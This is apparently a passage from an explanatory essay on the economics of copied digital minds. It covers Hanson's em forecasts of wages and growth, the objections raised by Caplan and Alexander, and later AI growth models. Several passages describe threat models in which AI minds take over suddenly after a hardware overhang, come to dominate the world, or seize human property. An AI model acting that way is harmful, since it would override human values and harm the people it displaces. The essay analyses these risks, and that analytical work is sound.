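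Sotala explains the advantage with Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. When a large group wants something that benefits every member, each person's contribution hardly affects the result, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. A copy who doesn't mind being deleted as long as other copies survive has much less reason to do so. Hanson had predicted in 1994 that uploads with this attitude to death would prevail, but he was thinking of the financial risks they would take, whereas Shulman was interested in how well they would cooperate.

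Superorganisms could push wages in either direction. A family that acts as one could limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, a possibility Hanson had mentioned only briefly. But if several such families had the same skills, they would still undercut each other, and a family whose members wanted nothing for themselves could accept the lowest wages. Wages would then fall to the cost of hardware even sooner than in Hanson's account.

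Low wages would not make such a family weak, because its combined income could still be large, as Hanson had told Hughes. Sotala adds that cheap copying may leave each copy poor if copies cooperate no better than people do, but that copies who pool their earnings could control a large fraction of the world's wealth. Shulman thought superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems but could also increase the risk of "overriding human values".

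### What happens to humans

In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that humans can prosper by owning capital as wages fall. This works only if the new population respects human property, which Sotala doesn't take for granted. He thinks the crucial risk is that people create minds that have very different goals from humanity's and are collectively better able to achieve them. He cites human extinction as a possible result.

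The risk is greater if the minds are designed. A copy of Hanson's lawyer starts out with her values, including whatever respect she has for contracts and other people's savings, while an AGI starts out with whatever values its designers managed to give it. A growth model can leave out this difference because both kinds of mind count as units of labour, but it could matter more to the humans than anything in the model.

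Hanson didn't promise humans a comfortable place in the new economy either. Sotala quotes his 2008 description of cities where billions of digital minds fit into the volume of a skyscraper, "paying astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". But people priced out of a city can still be rich if they own land or shares in it.

Hanson and the institute's researchers agreed that it would be dangerous if the software for digital minds arrived long after the hardware, because the first such minds would have far more computing power than they needed. Sotala calls this a "hardware overhang", and his sources include Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, also from the Munich conference. Hanson concluded that people should speed up uploading, while Sotala wanted them to prepare for a sudden takeover, since that would leave the least time to react. Sotala also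 complained that arguments about sudden takeovers distract from slower dangers. Digital minds might stay weak for years, or rival coalitions might keep each other in check, until some breakthrough upset the balance.

Hanson's essay was mostly a forecast with some policy advice, while Sotala's paper is much closer to a warning. Anna Salamon moved in the same direction in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter she wrote with Luke Muehlhauser for the book *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). They treated copying as one of several advantages AIs would have over people. Once the first human-level AI has been written, making more requires only hardware, and digital minds could soon outnumber humans. Hanson had used this premise to work out the effects on wages and growth, but Muehlhauser and Salamon used it to argue that machines could come to dominate the world, which would make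 the machines' goals all-important.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Hanson argued that their worry had little to do with how artificial or intelligent our descendants turn out to be. He said that values have always changed from one generation to the next, and that when the world changes faster, people live to see more of that change and conflict between generations gets worse. This is a better answer for uploads than for AGIs. An upload's values begin as a particular person's and drift from there, much as a family's do over the generations. A designed mind's values could start almost anywhere, so the history of parents and children is a less useful guide to them.

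## The Age of Em, its critics and later growth models

Hanson was working out how copied minds would live while Muehlhauser and Salamon were writing about the dangers of designed ones. He outlined his work in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), a talk at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference. Four years later he published the full version as a book.

### What the book assumes

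In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations exist and are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and sociology to one part of their lives after another. When a number is uncertain, he uses the most likely value or a simple one. In the introduction, he calls the result a baseline and says he is mainly predicting, not recommending.

Hanson assumes that ems arrive before comparable AI. From the progress he had seen, he judged that AI would then be less than halfway to human ability, so employers would need ems for a good while. He also assumes that em minds stay close to the originals, because nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them. An owner can copy an em, speed it up, slow it down and make a limited set of tweaks. In his 2012 talk, he ruled out merging two ems or extracting the part of one that handles music. He also assumes competitive markets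 with little regulation, since he thinks economists predict such markets best.

### Wages, growth and human wealth

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once companies have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. The contract lawyer's copies, who could live on 35 when their hardware cost 20, would fall well within that range. Talented ems would no longer earn more, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a dull one. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, Hanson adds that employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

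Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Hanson put the number of people copied at a few hundred in his talk and in a short article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

At any moment most ems would be "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a very slow speed. In Hanson's 2012 example, every day a thousand copies of a plumber each do a two-hour job, after which 999 of them end and one takes the rest of the day off. The survivor remembers working two hours a day, but if he is awake for 16 hours, the copies together spend 2,000 of their 2,014 waking hours each day on plumbing.

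Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month for the economy, compared with 18 months in his 1998 model. He bases this partly on the historical jumps between eras and partly on how fast factories could copy themselves. He gives the example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. This assumes that no essential part is much slower to make, since a single part that tied up the printer for a year would push the copying time past a year.

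Running ems faster would not help much. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, but it would also cost about a thousand times as much to run as an em at human speed.

Humans could no longer earn wages, but they would start out owning everything the em economy grew from, including land, shares and patents. An investment of $1,000 that grew with an economy doubling every month would be worth about $4 million after a year. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall while total wealth rises fast, and he compares humans to today's retirees. As in his 1994 account, this helps only people who own something, so he advises people to diversify away from wages ahead of time. He also expects the whole era to last only a year or two in human time.

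### What changed since 1994 and 2010

Hanson makes the same wage argument as in 1994, but now gives a figure. The argument still requires copies to compete, and in the passage on Econlib he says he is assuming that ems have not organised to avoid competing. Most of the new material describes how ems would live and work, such as clans that borrow money and are legally responsible for their members, bosses who run faster than their staff, and cities packed with hardware and cooling pipes.

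Hanson also refined his advice on timing. Emulation needs fast computers, detailed scans and good models of brain cells. If computers are ready last, he expects a broad transition that people anticipate. If scans come last, he expects a narrow one, and if cell models come last, a narrow one that takes people by surprise. In 1994 he urged researchers to speed up uploading in general, but he now recommends speeding up work on cell models, which would make the surprise less likely.

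"Economic Implications of Software Minds," the 2010 paper by Kaas and colleagues, covers any digital mind that can be copied. Hanson's *The Age of Em* covers only ems, which are copies of people, but in much more detail. It runs to roughly 150,000 words and includes two pages on how ems would swear. Hanson can describe ems in this detail because he can draw on psychology and other research about people, which he could not do for a mind that somebody designed.

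Hanson was far less worried about risk than the institute's researchers, though that contrast rests on their other writings, not on the 2010 paper. Anna Salamon's 2012 chapter presented the goals of machines as the central problem. Hanson expects the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appears, and thinks such an AI would be unlikely to then suddenly take over the world from one small place. The dangers he discusses, such as war and the theft of minds, are those of a competitive society with laws.

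### Caplan's objections

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book at length on Econlib. In a shorter post, Econlib (2016), he complained that Hanson gave biological humans an estimated 2% of the book, and said that an author with no view on whether ems are people would have given them half. Hanson answered that very little happens to humans in the em era, so giving them equal space would have made the book very short.

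Caplan's most damaging objection uses Hanson's own selection argument against him. If employers can copy anyone, Caplan argues, they would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. The em world would then look much like a world of designed AI, and analogies with ordinary people would be misleading.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that workers have always varied in how long they work and how submissive they are, yet we still understand them. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. He also denied that docile people make the best workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson argued that the most productive people alive today are the best evidence about ems, and asked Caplan to name any who fit his description.

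Caplan had said that if he was right about docility, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan responded with 23 quotations and lowered his figure to 80%. Hanson set four of the quotations aside and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19 (63%). Half of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like.

Neither Hanson nor Caplan could know who makes the best worker when copies are cheap, and most of the research Hanson relied on covers people who are free to quit. Hanson's 1994 essay is closer to Caplan's view than his replies to Caplan are, since in the essay he expected lenders to seek out people with extreme and pliable values. The wage forecast holds in either case, because docile ems would lower wages at least as much as ambitious ones.

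Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't drive ems with threats of pain, since slaves, unlike free workers, can't leave. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution. Hanson answered that slaves have rarely been very productive and that pain motivates people mainly in routine physical work. In the book he adds that low wages leave little profit in owning a worker. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also noted that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who expected decent treatment or die against their will. Caplan thought most humans, and therefore their courts, would not regard ems as human. If he is right about the courts, a volunteer's expectations would do little to protect her copies.

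Caplan called the monthly doubling time the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning, other regulations, scarce resources or any crucial task that ems did badly could hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that any city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. That prospect is a good reason to expect somebody to try, but it doesn't establish how fast the economy would grow if they succeeded. A doubled growth rate would mean a doubling time of about 90 months, compared with Hanson's one month, and neither man offered evidence that narrows the gap.

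Caplan's last objection was that ems might seize human property. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of doing so, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the yearly risk would be around 40%. Hanson said he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. This is a large concession, because humans in his scenario are supposed to live on their investments.

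### Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics, but in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* he doubted that ems would arrive before other forms of AI. He argued that engineers usually build something from scratch before they understand how biology does it. They made cars by studying combustion rather than imitating muscle. In 2016, emulation researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm.

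Alexander also thought Hanson judged AI and brain emulation by different standards. In surveys, AI researchers generally predicted human-level AI in less than 50 years. Hanson relied instead on his own informal conversations with experts, who told him their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way in 20 years, and he concluded that the rest would take centuries. But he cited a few enthusiastic futurists for his guess that emulation was about a century away.

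In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson called the timing a side issue on which he claimed less expertise. In *Chace on Age of Em*, he replied to another reviewer, Calum Chace, that his own estimate of which would come first was no more dogmatic than the opposite one. That was fair in 2016, but Alexander and Chace turned out to be right.

Alexander also objected that the ems would not stay human for long. Researchers could test changes on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong, so they would learn to alter minds much faster than Hanson expected. Employers could give every worker a permanent, precisely targeted stimulant, or control the part of the brain that produces reward. Alexander expected ems to end up as "cogs" that would not fall in love.

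Hanson thought this underrated how useful ordinary minds are. He argued that breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people keep up useful relationships. He added that Alexander, who held a demanding job and wrote long essays, was the sort of worker an em economy would copy unchanged. But he offered no assurances about the long run, and his answer depends on tweaks remaining crude, which Alexander had given a specific reason to doubt.

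### AI came first

By December 2026 AI systems do a great deal of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation researchers are still working on worms and flies, as the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* described. Hanson's scenario required AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and that condition has failed. Most of what he wrote about clans, romance and retirement depended on workers who remember being human. He had allowed for the possibility that his key assumptions would fail. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if they held, and in at least 10% overall.

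The copying argument also applies to AI that doesn't emulate a brain, since a company that has trained one capable AI can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, estimate that the Nvidia processors in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling roughly every ten months. They assume that each mind needs 10^15 operations per second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation would need 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, in which case the same processors could run only about 10,000 to 33,000 emulations.

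Hanson did plan to study a world of ordinary AI. George Mason University's proposal for the project, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, had a budget of $264,525 from Open Philanthropy for 2016 to 2019. In it, he assumed that human-level AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools, with no single company or government in control. He expected this transition to be smoother and easier to forecast than one to emulations, because software that does half a job can be worth a lot, while half an emulation is worth almost nothing. His point about partly capable software has held up well, since AI was useful long before it could replace whole workers. His picture of many separate tools fits today's large general-purpose models less well.

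Hanson has more recently restated his growth forecast in milder terms. In a post on AI risk that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he says that sometime in the next few centuries the economy will likely enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. In *The Age of Em* he had expected the change within about a century.

### Pay and the price of computing

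Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, has worked out what AI would do to human pay. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, imagines an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. The amount X of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

Here L is human labour, Q is the computing power that firms use on the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. AI can do a task in principle if α is finite, but firms may leave the task to people if α is very high.

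Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and live performance, is supplementary. As computing power grows, AI moves into every bottleneck. A worker who competes with it then earns

W = A × CEU

A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the computing power needed to replace a worker in the most demanding task she can do. People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than replacing them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

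This resembles Hanson's 1998 rule that wages fall to what a computer must earn, but in Restrepo's model wages need not fall. In an invented economy with only one kind of work, suppose a person makes 10 loaves a day and 100 units of computing power do the same. Each unit is worth a tenth of a loaf, so the person earns 10 loaves. If better software lets 50 units do the job, replacing her takes half as much computing power, but each unit is worth twice as much, so she still earns 10 loaves.

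Some wages can fall when there are many kinds of work, but Restrepo proves that total wages can't drop below their level before AI. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way. Under constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per head as they did before AI. If they had been earning less than that in the economy with AI, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't have been earning less.

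The proof requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes this but thinks AI would help expand the supply of such inputs.

In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero even when wages hold up, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. Hanson expects the share of income that goes to wages to rise. They differ mainly because Hanson counts ems' earnings as wages, while Restrepo would count them as income from computing. In both accounts, people who own no hardware or other capital get a shrinking share of total income.

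The path of wages also depends on whether computing power or software limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If software is the limit, each breakthrough can put people out of a task at once. When AI becomes able to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

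### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as the natives, and there is enough capital for everyone, wages stay the same. If their skills differ, both sides gain from trade and the natives' total pay rises, though workers in some occupations lose. When machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise quickly, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable.

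One way for wages to fall is for robots to draw investment away from the equipment that people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, robots work alone in one sector, while people work with equipment in another. As robots improve, investors move capital to them until both sectors pay the same return. Wages then rise only if

g_B > α/(1 − α) × g_A

where g_B is the growth rate of workers' technology, g_A is the growth rate of robot efficiency, and α is now the share of income that goes to equipment in the human sector. If that share is a third, workers' technology must improve more than half as fast as robots do. With robots improving by 20% a year, it would have to improve by more than 10%, against about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Restrepo's workers don't need equipment, so they escape this problem.

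The other threat is a fixed resource such as land, which Trammell and Korinek model in the way Hanson did. If technical progress improves only machines, wages rise when

ᾱ > ρ

where ᾱ is the share of income that goes to everything except land. The number ρ measures how easily machines replace people, and it equals 1 when they are perfect substitutes. Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income. At 5%, ᾱ is 0.95, and wages would fall only if ρ were higher than that. In economists' terms, the elasticity of substitution would have to exceed 20, which means that a 1% change in the relative cost of people and machines would shift the ratio in which firms use them by more than 20%.

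An em that can do everything its original could is a perfect substitute, so ρ is 1 and wages fall, as Hanson predicted. If an AI is worse than people at a few things, or just different from them, ρ could be below the threshold, and the same abundance of machines would then raise wages.

Trammell and Korinek find that, with a 5% land share, full automation would multiply the steady growth rate more than tenfold. By their formula the factor is about 13, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to a little over a year. That is close to the 18 months in Hanson's 1998 model and much longer than the one month in *The Age of Em*.

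They think machines could in principle do all the work that people do. Even then, Korinek suggests, customers may still want humans for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and people may be needed to judge whether AI is acting on human values. People still spend money on horses and sailboats even though engines have replaced them, but Trammell and Korinek don't think economic theory can predict how much such old-fashioned services would pay.
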